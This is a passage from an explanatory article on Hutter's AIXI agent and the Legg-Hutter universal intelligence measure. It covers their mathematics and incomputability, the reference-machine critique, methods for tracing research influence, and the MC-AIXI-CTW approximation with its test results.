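# Have AIXI and the universal intelligence measure influenced practical AI systems or policy?

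## What do AIXI and the universal intelligence measure say?

AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, infers from experience how they work, and acts to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University and Google DeepMind, introduced it in 2000. In 2007, Hutter and Shane Legg, then at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, published a full account of the universal intelligence measure. This formula, also called the Legg-Hutter score, gives any agent a single score for its performance across all the tasks a computer could pose. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. The research tradition based on AIXI and the measure is called universal AI.

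AIXI and the universal intelligence measure are precisely defined, but no computer can compute either exactly. Anyone who wants to use them has to approximate them or borrow the ideas behind them, many of which are decades older than AIXI. Judging what the theory has changed therefore requires knowing what it states and which parts were new.

### Predicting with programs

Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test answer 10. But the four numbers alone don't determine the answer, because the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces them for $k = 1$ to $4$, and its fifth value is 58. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses this example to show how much people rely on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data.

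Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, gave that preference a mathematical form. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) assigns probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a general-purpose computer, print them. In the modern form of the method, called Solomonoff induction, every possible explanation is a computer program. The method discards programs that fail to reproduce the data so far and gives each remaining program the weight $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict the next symbol, one adds up the weights of the remaining programs that continue with a 10, does the same for those that continue with a 58, and compares the totals. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal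 Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes the result as a combination of algorithmic information theory, which studies information in terms of program length, and the Bayesian framework, which starts from prior probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives.

An object's Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a string of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov reached the idea independently in 1963–64. According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff had the idea first, but his work attracted little notice until Kolmogorov began to cite it in 1968, and by then the idea was already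 known by Kolmogorov's name.

Solomonoff also proved that the method learns to predict data from any computable source $\mu$, meaning one whose probabilities a program could calculate. The expected squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all future steps, stays below roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$, which is about 350 for a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe. Because the sum is finite, the gap must shrink towards zero. The bound is lower for simpler sources.

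### From predicting to acting

Unlike a predictor, which only observes, an agent takes actions that change what it will observe next. Such agents are usually studied through reinforcement learning, in which an agent is trained by rewards for what it does. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best policy with fair coins is always to guess one, but if the coins are biased it may be better to guess zero or two, and a good learner will notice the bias and change its guess.

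Much of the difficulty comes from time. One of their agents quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle and sticks to it. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle from then on. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. To maximize its total reward, an agent has to weigh present reward against what it might learn.

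If the agent knows the probabilities that govern its environment, decision theory already supplies the answer. The agent considers each action, averages over the possible responses, assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, and works back to the present. When Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, presented this case in 2000, he remarked that there was "nothing remarkable or new here". The new step came next. Real agents do not know the true probabilities, so Hutter extended Solomonoff's prior to environments that respond to actions and put it where the true probabilities had stood. The result is AIXI, which Hutter worked out at length in a 2005 book. The simplest version fits on one line, here in the notation of Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*:

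$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- Each $q$ is a program that stands for one possible environment, and $U$ is the reference machine, the universal computer that runs it. The condition under the last sum admits only programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, would return exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ in question. Programs that contradict what has already happened fall away, and this is how AIXI learns.
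- The term $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is Solomonoff's weight for a program of length $\ell(q)$.
- The bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle $k$ to the end of the agent's lifetime, cycle $m$.
- The sums over $o$ and $r$ average over the environment's possible responses, and each "max" selects the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent will see each response before it has to act again.
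- The "arg max" at the front returns the action that begins the best plan.

Suppose that one cycle remains and only two programs fit the history. Under the first, which is 3 bits long, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. Under the second, which is 5 bits long, the rewards are reversed. Pressing left is then worth $2^{-3} = 0.125$ and pressing right $2^{-5} \approx 0.031$, so AIXI presses left. The full rule does the same calculation with every program, over every possible future up to cycle $m$.

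*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Hutter and Legg, explains that AIXI explores only when it expects the information to bring more reward later. The formula does not reward curiosity for its own sake, so how much AIXI explores depends on its prior.

### The measure

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and distilled them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formula is a translation of that sentence:

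$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi,\mu)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment. $V(\pi,\mu)$ is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, which represents its "ability to achieve goals". The set $E$ represents the "wide range" and contains every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1. This cap keeps the sum finite and removes the need to decide how much future rewards count. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. Infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight, and Legg and Hutter wanted an agent to benefit, on average, from using Occam's razor.

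Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a simple learner that keeps a table of its actions and their results. Nine times in ten, the learner repeats the action that has brought the most reward, and otherwise it acts at random. They rank it above Deep Blue because it picks up easy regularities in almost every environment, while Deep Blue is superb in one fairly complex environment and useless in others. They were less sure how people would rank. Much of the human brain serves the human senses, so they wondered whether some learning algorithms might score higher.

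A toy version with three environments shows how the formula works. A specialist earns full reward in environment A and nothing in B or C, while a generalist earns half the reward in each. The table gives each environment's complexity on two reference machines and the resulting weight.

| Environment | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit (weight 0.5) | 3 bits (weight 0.125) | 1 | 0.5 |
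| B | 2 bits (weight 0.25) | 1 bit (weight 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 bits (weight 0.125) | 2 bits (weight 0.25) | 0 | 0.5 |

On machine 1 the specialist scores $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ and the generalist $0.5 \times (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 0.4375$. The specialist wins despite failing two of the three tasks, because the task it has mastered is the simplest on that machine and carries more weight than the other two combined. On machine 2, with the same rewards, the specialist scores 0.125 and the generalist 0.4375, so the generalist wins. Deep Blue similarly ranks low because chess takes many bits to describe and so carries little weight. The measure favours breadth only to the extent that the weights are spread out, and the weights depend on the choice of reference machine.

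### Neither can be computed

No algorithm can calculate $K$ for every object. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that prints a given string requires knowing what every shorter program does, including any that never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs stop. The same problem makes the score incomputable, because its weights depend on $K$, and AIXI incomputable, because it sums over programs. Hutter's 2012 article calls AIXI "limit-computable", which means that a procedure can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but without indicating when it has settled.

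Limiting program size and running time makes the rule computable but not practical. Hutter's 2000 paper included such a version. Its computing time per cycle is on the order of $t \cdot 2^{l}$ for programs of up to $l$ bits that each run for $t$ steps. Even with $l = 100$, about the size of a dozen typed characters, there are more than $10^{30}$ programs. Later researchers ran much cruder approximations on small games.

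Legg and Hutter did not regard incomputability as a fatal objection to the measure, arguing that they were offering a definition, which need not also be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities. Nobody can check this in full, but statisticians still test sequences for the regularities they can think of. Similarly, one might test an agent by running it in randomly drawn environments and weighting the results. Legg and Hutter left that work for later. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, state that they use the score for formal grounding and do not mean it literally.

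Because AIXI considers only computable environments, its own incomputability also prevents it from considering an environment that contains itself or a second AIXI. It therefore reasons about the world as if it were outside it. Genewein and colleagues count this among the theory's shortcomings and point to a 2025 extension that allows for agents that are part of their environment.

### The free choice of reference machine

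Program length depends on the machine that runs the program, much as the length of a text depends on its language. The theory does not specify which machine to use, and Solomonoff's 1964 paper already discussed how much the results depend on this choice. Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed length, so changing the machine shifts every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. A predictor on a badly chosen machine makes only a limited number of extra mistakes.

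Hutter's 2000 paper described AIXI's dependence on the choice of machine as slight. Scores are more sensitive to this choice than predictions are, because the weights depend exponentially on complexity, so a 100-bit interpreter can change a weight by a factor of $2^{100}$. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the machine can change the relative intelligence of two agents, as it does in the toy example, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

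*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that a universal prior does not guarantee that AIXI behaves well. Its main device is the "dogmatic prior", which is built around a policy called the dogma. The dogma can be any policy that a program can carry out, however foolish. One environment behaves normally while the agent follows the dogma, but the first deviation sends the agent to "hell", where it gets zero reward forever. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and the ordinary universal mixture of environments a weight of $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. The prior is still universal because it gives every computable environment some weight.

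As long as an agent with this prior obeys, the hellish environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so no observation can shift its belief from one to the other. The probability it assigns to hell if it disobeys therefore stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, disobeying is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$, so AIXI obeys whenever it expects obeying to be worth more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is 99 per cent sure that any deviation would ruin it, and because it keeps obeying, it never finds out that this is wrong.

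Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which the agent earns 1 for every bit it predicts correctly. If the dogma is to get every third bit right, AIXI earns a third of the available reward, less than it would by tossing a coin. AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when scored with another, a corollary they title "Some AIXIs are Stupid". Any computable policy, even doing nothing, can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it.

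These results undermined most of what supporters had said about AIXI's optimality. In 2000 Hutter, who invented AIXI, had offered strong arguments that it was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. One formal support was a proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy and any rival there is an environment that gives full reward for the policy's choice where the two first differ, and none for the rival's. The other main support was AIXI's maximal intelligence score, which holds only when the agent and the measure use the same machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain".

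Solomonoff prediction still works with a badly chosen machine, and AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what other actions would have led to. The same problem affects Bayesian reinforcement learners in general if their priors can be chosen freely. Leike and Hutter call their machines unnatural, but ruling out unnatural machines would require a satisfactory definition of a natural one, and nobody has one. Markus Müller made the most serious attempt they cite, in 2010, but it failed because the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist. Requiring that the chosen machine need only a short interpreter to imitate an ordinary one is not enough either, since seven bits suffice for a dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Forcing the agent to explore more does help. A modified agent called BayesExp provably approaches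 the best achievable reward on average whatever the machine, but it does so by trying actions that, by its own estimates, are likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

The narrower claim in Genewein and colleagues' account still holds. No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments and weighted by the universal prior. This is close to a restatement of the definition, since AIXI is defined as the best agent under that prior. The prior itself depends on the choice of machine.

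### What was inherited and what was new

Hutter openly credits earlier work, listing the theory's ingredients in a 2012 article as "Ockham, Epicurus, Turing, Bayes, Solomonoff, Kolmogorov, and Bellman". Richard Bellman's equation, from the 1950s, underlies planning over many steps. The table separates these earlier ideas from the theory's additions.

| Element | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, environment and reward signal | Reinforcement learning, with a close parallel in control theory | Inherited |
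| Choosing actions by expected total reward | Sequential decision theory, including Bellman's work | Inherited |
| Revising beliefs in the light of evidence | Bayesian statistics | Inherited |
| Keeping every explanation that fits, and favouring simple ones | Epicurus and Ockham | Inherited |
| Weighting programs by length in order to predict | Solomonoff, 1964 | Inherited |
| Measuring simplicity by the shortest program | Solomonoff and Kolmogorov, 1960s | Inherited |
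| Solomonoff's prior over environments that respond to actions, used for planning | Hutter, 2000 | Added |
| A formal ranking of agents by intelligence, later a single score | Hutter, 2000; Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Added |

The additions are real but smaller than the name "universal AI" might suggest. Legg and Hutter report that one of the most common reactions to their measure was that everybody knew it already. They partly agreed, because someone who accepts reinforcement learning as the general framework and adds Occam's razor and some complexity theory will arrive at the equation fairly directly. But they replied that nobody had put the pieces together in this way before, and that arguing that the equation captures intelligence was a separate piece of work. Using complexity theory to grade intelligence also had precedents. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin raised the possibility in 1982,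 and in the late 1990s José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues built the C-Test, a set of letter-sequence puzzles graded by a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity, and tried it on people. The 2007 measure extended that approach from static puzzles to environments that respond to what the agent does.

AIXI is distinctive because it plans using a prior over interactive environments based on program length. The universal intelligence measure is distinctive because it averages an agent's rewards over such environments, giving the simple ones the most weight. Training a system with rewards and treating good compression as a sign of understanding can both be explained without AIXI, since a team may have taken the first from reinforcement learning alone and the second from Solomonoff or Kolmogorov.

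## How can one tell whether a theory changed practice?

A product's resemblance to the theory is weak evidence that the theory influenced it, because older ideas can lead to the same design. Research evaluators have struggled with this problem since the 1960s, mostly in studies of weapons, medicine and social policy. Their methods and the lessons of their mistakes also apply to AIXI and the universal intelligence measure.

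### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), Carol Weiss described seven ways social research enters public policy. Later scholars often group such uses into three kinds.

Instrumental use means applying research directly to a decision or a product. US officials do this when they put census counts into the formula that divides seats in Congress among the states. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) treats such cases as exceptions. It cites an estimate that evidence-based programmes received about $1.2 billion of the $670 billion in US non-military discretionary spending in 2011, less than 0.2 per cent. Weiss wrote that most studies seemed to come and go "without leaving any discernible mark". She thought commissioned research could steer a decision only if many conditions held at once,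 including a well-defined decision, clear findings that arrived in time, and no strong opposing political interest.

Conceptual use means that research changes how people think about a problem, even if nobody can point to a decision that depended on it. Weiss believed that most social research has its effect this way, as ideas gradually enter the thinking of officials and the informed public. She called the process enlightenment, but warned that it spreads wrong and oversimplified ideas along with sound ones.

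Symbolic use of research lends authority to something already decided. Weiss mentions agencies that ally themselves with well-known researchers to raise their prestige. A start-up would be doing much the same if it built its product without AIXI and then showed investors the equation on a slide.

The William T. Grant Foundation describes how researchers separate the three kinds of research use in real deliberations. They find each reference to research and check whether the speaker uses it to argue for a way of understanding the issue (conceptual), to argue for a particular action (instrumental) or to support a decision already made (symbolic). But in a survey of 833 government officials, all three kinds played a significant role at the same time, and the National Research Council doubts that users can sort their own use into such categories. Classifying a documented act, such as a design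 choice or a line in a funding proposal, is therefore safer than classifying somebody's state of mind.

### Studies that traced inventions back to research

In the mid-1960s the US Department of Defense studied what its research spending had produced. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) is the final report. Teams of specialists examined 20 weapon systems, including the Polaris missile and the C-141 transport aircraft, for science and technology that earlier equipment of the same kind had lacked. They traced these advances to 710 documented "events", each a new idea and the work that first tested it. An interim account classed 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only 0.3 per cent came from undirected science, which researchers pursue without a practical goal.

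The study's design partly explains that last figure. Each team had about three months per system and relied on people's memories and searches of old files. For most systems the teams found 100 to 150 contributions but had time to examine only some of them in detail. They also left out everything before 1945, so Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations were not counted, although engineers had learned them as students. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that people who knew no wave mechanics would hardly have invented the transistor. A search for traces of AIXI can miss influence in a similar way, because people who learn an idea from a course or textbook often have no reason to record its source.

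The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, began a study called TRACES in 1967. It traced five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the videotape recorder, through events as far back as the 1850s. About 70 per cent of the events were research without a practical mission, and this research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The history of magnetic ferrites, for example, runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the computer memories of the 1950s. Kostoff (1995), in *Federal Research Impact Assessment*, concluded that Hindsight's two-decade window had left out much of the contribution of basic research, and that some histories must cover eight or nine decades.

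Zach Pirtle and Jared Moore compared the two projects in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) and pointed to other differences that may matter more than the window. Hindsight studied upgrades to existing weapons, while TRACES studied new inventions. The TRACES teams also classified events independently and without detailed rules, so some of their "non-mission" research might have counted as technology in Hindsight. Each agency ended up with results that favoured the kind of research it paid for. In *H – Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, Lane (2023) accuses the National Science Foundation of using unscientific studies to discredit Hindsight.

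Both projects began with successes and worked backwards. Kostoff says evaluators prefer this direction because hardly anyone keeps records that would let them follow research forwards, and because sponsors have little interest in research that may have gone nowhere. But a study of successes alone cannot show how often a theory leads to anything. A list of successful AI systems whose designers mention AIXI has the same defect, because it omits the successful systems whose designers never mention it and the projects that started from AIXI and failed.

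A 2017 article in *Science* by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used citations, rather than hand-picked cases, to measure the distance between research papers and patents. According to Kellogg Insight, a business-school magazine, a paper that a patent cites directly has a distance of 1. If no patent cites a paper but a distance-1 paper does, its distance is 2, and so on. Patents' distances from papers are counted in the same way. Among papers with at least one citation, 80 per cent connect to a later patent through a chain of citations, and 61 per cent of patents connect back to a paper. However, patents directly cite fewer than 5 per cent of all academic papers.

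A connection through a chain of citations is much weaker than influence. If, for illustration, each citation had an even chance of marking real dependence on the earlier work, a chain of three would have a one in eight chance of marking dependence all the way through. Even a direct citation from a patent can mislead, because the references on a patent's front page serve to establish whether the invention is new, and lawyers or examiners may have added works the inventor never read. Much AI software also has no patent, so a lack of patent links is little evidence that a theory did not influence it.

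The studies give a rough idea of how long research takes to affect practice. In Hindsight's data, basic research aimed at a specific problem was used in weapons after about nine years, and some undirected research took 20 years or more. Jones likewise speaks of discoveries paying off within "a couple of decades". AIXI dates from 2000, so it is no longer too early to look for its effects, although the longest histories in TRACES suggest that some may not have appeared yet.

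### Testimony, citations, code, policy documents and careers

People who took part in a project can give reasons that no document contains. But people who know how a project turned out tend to misremember what they thought beforehand. An engineer who first learns of AIXI after building a system may later remember it as having guided the design. Some participants also have a stake in the answer, since theorists benefit from large claims of influence and companies benefit from looking original. A design note written before the outcome was known therefore deserves more trust than an interview given ten years later.

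Citations are easier to date than memories, but they can overstate influence, because authors also cite to define a term, please a reviewer, acknowledge a predecessor or draw attention to their own earlier work. Legg himself co-authored the 2015 Atari paper that cited Legg and Hutter. Citations can also understate influence, because most authors stop citing well-known ideas such as Bayes' theorem.

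Tracing the ancestry of an algorithm or a piece of code depends less on knowing anyone's motives. If a program's central procedure approximates the AIXI equation, and the paper that introduced it derives it from that equation step by step, the connection is in the program itself. Even so, the same procedure may have an older source, or its inventors may have found it by trial and error and added the derivation afterwards. A borrowed part may also contribute nothing useful, which engineers can check by removing it and measuring whether performance falls.

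A theory can affect what people must do if a policy document takes a definition or requirement from it, but an entry in the bibliography may show only that an adviser suggested the source. Statutes rarely include references, so investigators have to look for a theory's influence in drafts, consultations and hearings.

Researchers can bring unpublished know-how to a new job. Project Hindsight found that the transfer of science into technology relied heavily on personal contact. But a researcher with a doctorate on AIXI has also learned programming, statistics and ordinary reinforcement learning, and an employer may want only those skills. The researcher's career is evidence that the theory influenced practice if they later made choices that colleagues with different training did not make.

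### What national assessments require

The best-known national exercise is the United Kingdom's Research Excellence Framework, which helps determine how much public money universities receive for research. It defines impact as an effect, change or benefit beyond academia. Universities submit case studies that name the underlying research, describe its effect and list sources that can corroborate the claim. Panels of academics and research users then grade the effect by its reach and significance. The research must have made a distinct and material contribution, meaning that the effect would have been absent or much smaller without it. Because universities choose and write their own cases, the collection shows successes and can't be used to calculate how often research has an effect beyond academia.

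A 1993 United States law requires federal agencies to set performance goals and indicators for their programmes. The National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) advises funders to build evaluation into a programme from the start, but it is too late to do that for AIXI, which was published in 2000.

In *What is social impact of research*, Bornmann splits the effect of research on society into products, use and benefits. A program based on AIXI would be a product. If a company ran the program, that would be use, but it would count as a benefit only if somebody were better off as a result. Evidence for one of these does not establish the next.

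### Common causes and resemblances noticed afterwards

A common cause is an earlier idea that produced both the theory and the practice. For example, AIXI and many practical planning programs both use Bellman's equation. The programs would share this feature with AIXI even if Hutter had never published.

Scholars who compare manuscripts use shared mistakes to trace copying. Two scribes can each arrive at the correct text on their own, but they seldom make the same odd mistake, so a shared mistake suggests that one copied from the other or that both copied from the same source. Similarly, if a system plans with a prior over interactive environments like AIXI's, that suggests AIXI influenced it, since older ideas alone can hardly explain such a system. The parts AIXI inherited, such as reward and planning, are much weaker signs.

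The other common error is to treat a resemblance noticed afterwards as evidence of influence. This is easy to do with AIXI because it is by definition the best possible general agent under its prior, so an observer can describe almost any system that gets better at a wider range of tasks as a step towards it, whatever the designers had read. It helps to check when people on the project first mentioned the connection. If nobody did until the system worked, the comparison may explain the system well, but it isn't evidence of how the system came about.

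One can catch both errors by asking what would be different if Hutter and Legg had never published this work. Independent discoveries sometimes provide evidence for answering this kind of question. In 1998 *Nature* printed two papers back to back in which separate teams reported the same mechanism in the immune system, so losing either paper would have changed little. The idea of Kolmogorov complexity would likewise have survived without Solomonoff, since Kolmogorov reached it independently.

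Without the theory, the same development might still have happened later or in another form. Kostoff argues that the entrepreneurs in a sequel to TRACES sped up their innovations, but that many other people could have used the necessary knowledge once it existed. A theory that brings a development forward by five years has influenced it, but less than a theory without which it would never have happened.

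### How much a citation is worth

An invented example shows why the source of a citation matters. Suppose that an investigator initially gives a 30 per cent chance that the theory influenced a certain system, and then finds that the paper describing the system cites the theory. If there was influence, such a citation is 90 per cent likely. But the theorist is a co-author of the paper, so even without influence the citation is 60 per cent likely. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of influence:

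$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.27}{0.69} \approx 39\%$$

The citation raises the probability of influence by only nine percentage points. If the authors had no ties to the theorist and would cite the theory without influence only 10 per cent of the time, replacing 0.6 with 0.1 would give $0.27/0.34$, or about 79 per cent. The citation is equally likely under influence in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how likely it was to appear without influence.

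A missing citation is evidence against influence. In the case of the independent authors, it would lower the probability of influence from 30 per cent to about 5 per cent, because authors who had been influenced would probably have cited the work. A missing citation is much weaker evidence if authors in the field rarely cite their sources or if the system is secret. Ten papers that copy a reference from one another are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

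### A grading scale

Four grades describe how well the evidence connects the theory to a product, test or decision. Each claim gets the highest grade whose requirements it meets. The grades do not measure how much the connection mattered, since a toy program can be based directly on AIXI without affecting practice.

| Grade | What the evidence has to show | What would lower the grade |
|---|---|---|
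| Direct descent | A documented chain leads from AIXI or the measure to the result, which contains something that earlier work did not supply | An older source for the same element |
| Documented motivation | The people responsible recorded, at or near the time, that the theory led them to a particular choice | The account first appeared after the success, or the choice came before they knew the theory |
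| Shared vocabulary | The people responsible used the theory's terms or cited it, but no record connects it to a choice they made | The terms were already common in older fields |
| Resemblance only | The result looks like something in the theory, and no record connects them | Nothing, as this is the lowest grade |

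## Has any working AI system been built from AIXI?

Researchers have built several small AI systems from AIXI. The best known is MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng, Marcus Hutter, William Uther and David Silver first described in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) and published in a journal in 2011. It learned tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a version of Pac-Man with restricted vision, starting without knowledge of the rules. The 2009 paper presented it as the first practical agent built from the theory. The program's structure supports that description, because each half of it replaces a specific part of the AIXI equation.

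### From the equation to a program

MC-AIXI-CTW replaces AIXI's sum over programs with context tree weighting, a data-compression algorithm from 1995. It replaces AIXI's exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and was already used in computer Go programs.

To make predictions, the agent writes its whole experience as a string of bits. A prediction suffix tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. Each leaf of the tree matches a particular ending of the string and holds a probability that the next bit is 1. Veness and colleagues give the example of a tree with three leaves, for strings that end in 1, 10 and 00. After 1110, the matching leaf is the one for 10, which gives a probability of 0.3 that the next bit is 1.

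The agent learns these probabilities by counting. If a leaf has seen $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, its estimate for another 1 is

$$\frac{b + \tfrac{1}{2}}{a + b + 1}.$$

A new leaf starts at one half, and after one 0 and three 1s it gives $3.5/5 = 0.7$.

Since the agent doesn't know which tree suits its environment, it averages over all trees up to a chosen depth $D$, much as AIXI averages over programs. A tree that takes $\Gamma$ bits to describe starts with the weight $2^{-\Gamma}$, so simple trees count for more. The three-leaf tree takes five bits when $D = 3$, so it starts with a weight of 1/32. Listing the trees one by one would take on the order of $2^{2^D}$ steps, which is infeasible at the experiments' depths of 32 to 96. Context tree weighting computes the same average in a number of steps proportional to $D$. Veness and colleagues adapted it for agents by using the agent's actions as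 context and predicting only the observations and rewards that follow.

Exact planning would need a branch for every action and every response. In the Pac-Man test there are four actions and $2^{16}$ possible observations, so looking four steps ahead would take $2^{72}$ branches, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, even without counting the different rewards. The agent instead samples a few hundred or a few thousand futures per decision. Each sample has four stages:

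1. The agent moves down the search tree it has built so far. It favours actions with a high average reward or few previous tries, and draws the environment's responses from the context-tree model.
2. At the edge of the tree it adds a new node.
3. From there it plays random actions until it reaches its planning horizon.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates the average at every node it passed through.

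When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best average. With unlimited samples, these averages would converge to the values that exact planning gives for the same model.

The agent meets the requirements for direct descent from AIXI because its inventors derived it step by step from the AIXI equation, and because it plans with a mixture of interactive environments weighted by simplicity, the feature that distinguishes AIXI from earlier theories. The two algorithms it uses are older than the agent and were developed independently of AIXI.

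The approximation also loses most of AIXI's generality. A suffix tree can use only the last $D$ bits of history. In the Pac-Man test, each cycle takes 26 bits and $D$ is 96, so those bits cover fewer than four cycles.

### What MC-AIXI-CTW could do

The 2011 version of *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* reports tests on nine tasks, most of them standard small problems from earlier research. In Tiger, for example, the agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a pot of gold. It can open a door at once or listen first, which carries a small penalty and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. The table lists the eight tasks with numerical scores. Each task has a different reward scale, so the scores can't be compared between rows.

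| Task | Average reward per cycle | Cycles of experience | Sampled futures per decision | Search time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 0.50 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.24 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.60 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
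| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

These scores are optimal or close to it. In Kuhn poker, which uses only a king, a queen and a jack, the most a player in the agent's position can average against a perfect opponent is 1/18 per round, which rounds to 0.06. The experiments ran on a workstation with two four-core processors and 24 gigabytes of memory. But the agent learned slowly, needing half a million cycles to master tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random.

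MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two other learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every task where the team could compare them. U-Tree had no public reference version, so the team wrote and tuned its own.

In another experiment, the team tested how much the tree search contributed by replacing it with a simpler planner that tries each first action, continues with random actions and averages the results. The simpler planner scored almost the same on six of the eight tasks and clearly lower on the other two, rock-paper-scissors (0.20 against 0.25) and Extended Tiger (−0.97 against 3.97), where the agent has to sit, listen, stand up and open a door in the right order. On most of these problems, a good model of the environment mattered more than deep planning.

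Pac-Man was the largest test, with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent received 16 bits per cycle rather than a view of the maze. These bits indicated adjacent walls, ghosts and food in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active. Its average reward rose over 250,000 cycles and was higher with more sampling. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

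MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI, could not rely on AIXI's way of deciding when to explore because it looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead, too few for most benefits of exploring to show up. The team instead made it take random actions at a rate that declined over time. They also wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound, the kinds of data on which deep neural networks would soon succeed.

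The agent has had a modest academic afterlife. The Australian National University's research portal lists 119 Scopus citations for *A Monte-Carlo AIXI approximation*.

### Approximations in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still building agents of this kind, at about the same scale. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, introduced AIQI, which has no model of its environment. It predicts how much reward will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random to explore. AIQI learns the total reward over the next $H$ cycles only after those cycles have passed, so it inserts past totals into its history at regular intervals and uses several predictors in rotation. Kim and Lee proved that the agent eventually comes as close as desired to the best achievable reward. The proof assumes that the predictors' hypotheses include the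 truth about the rewards that AIQI's own behaviour produces.

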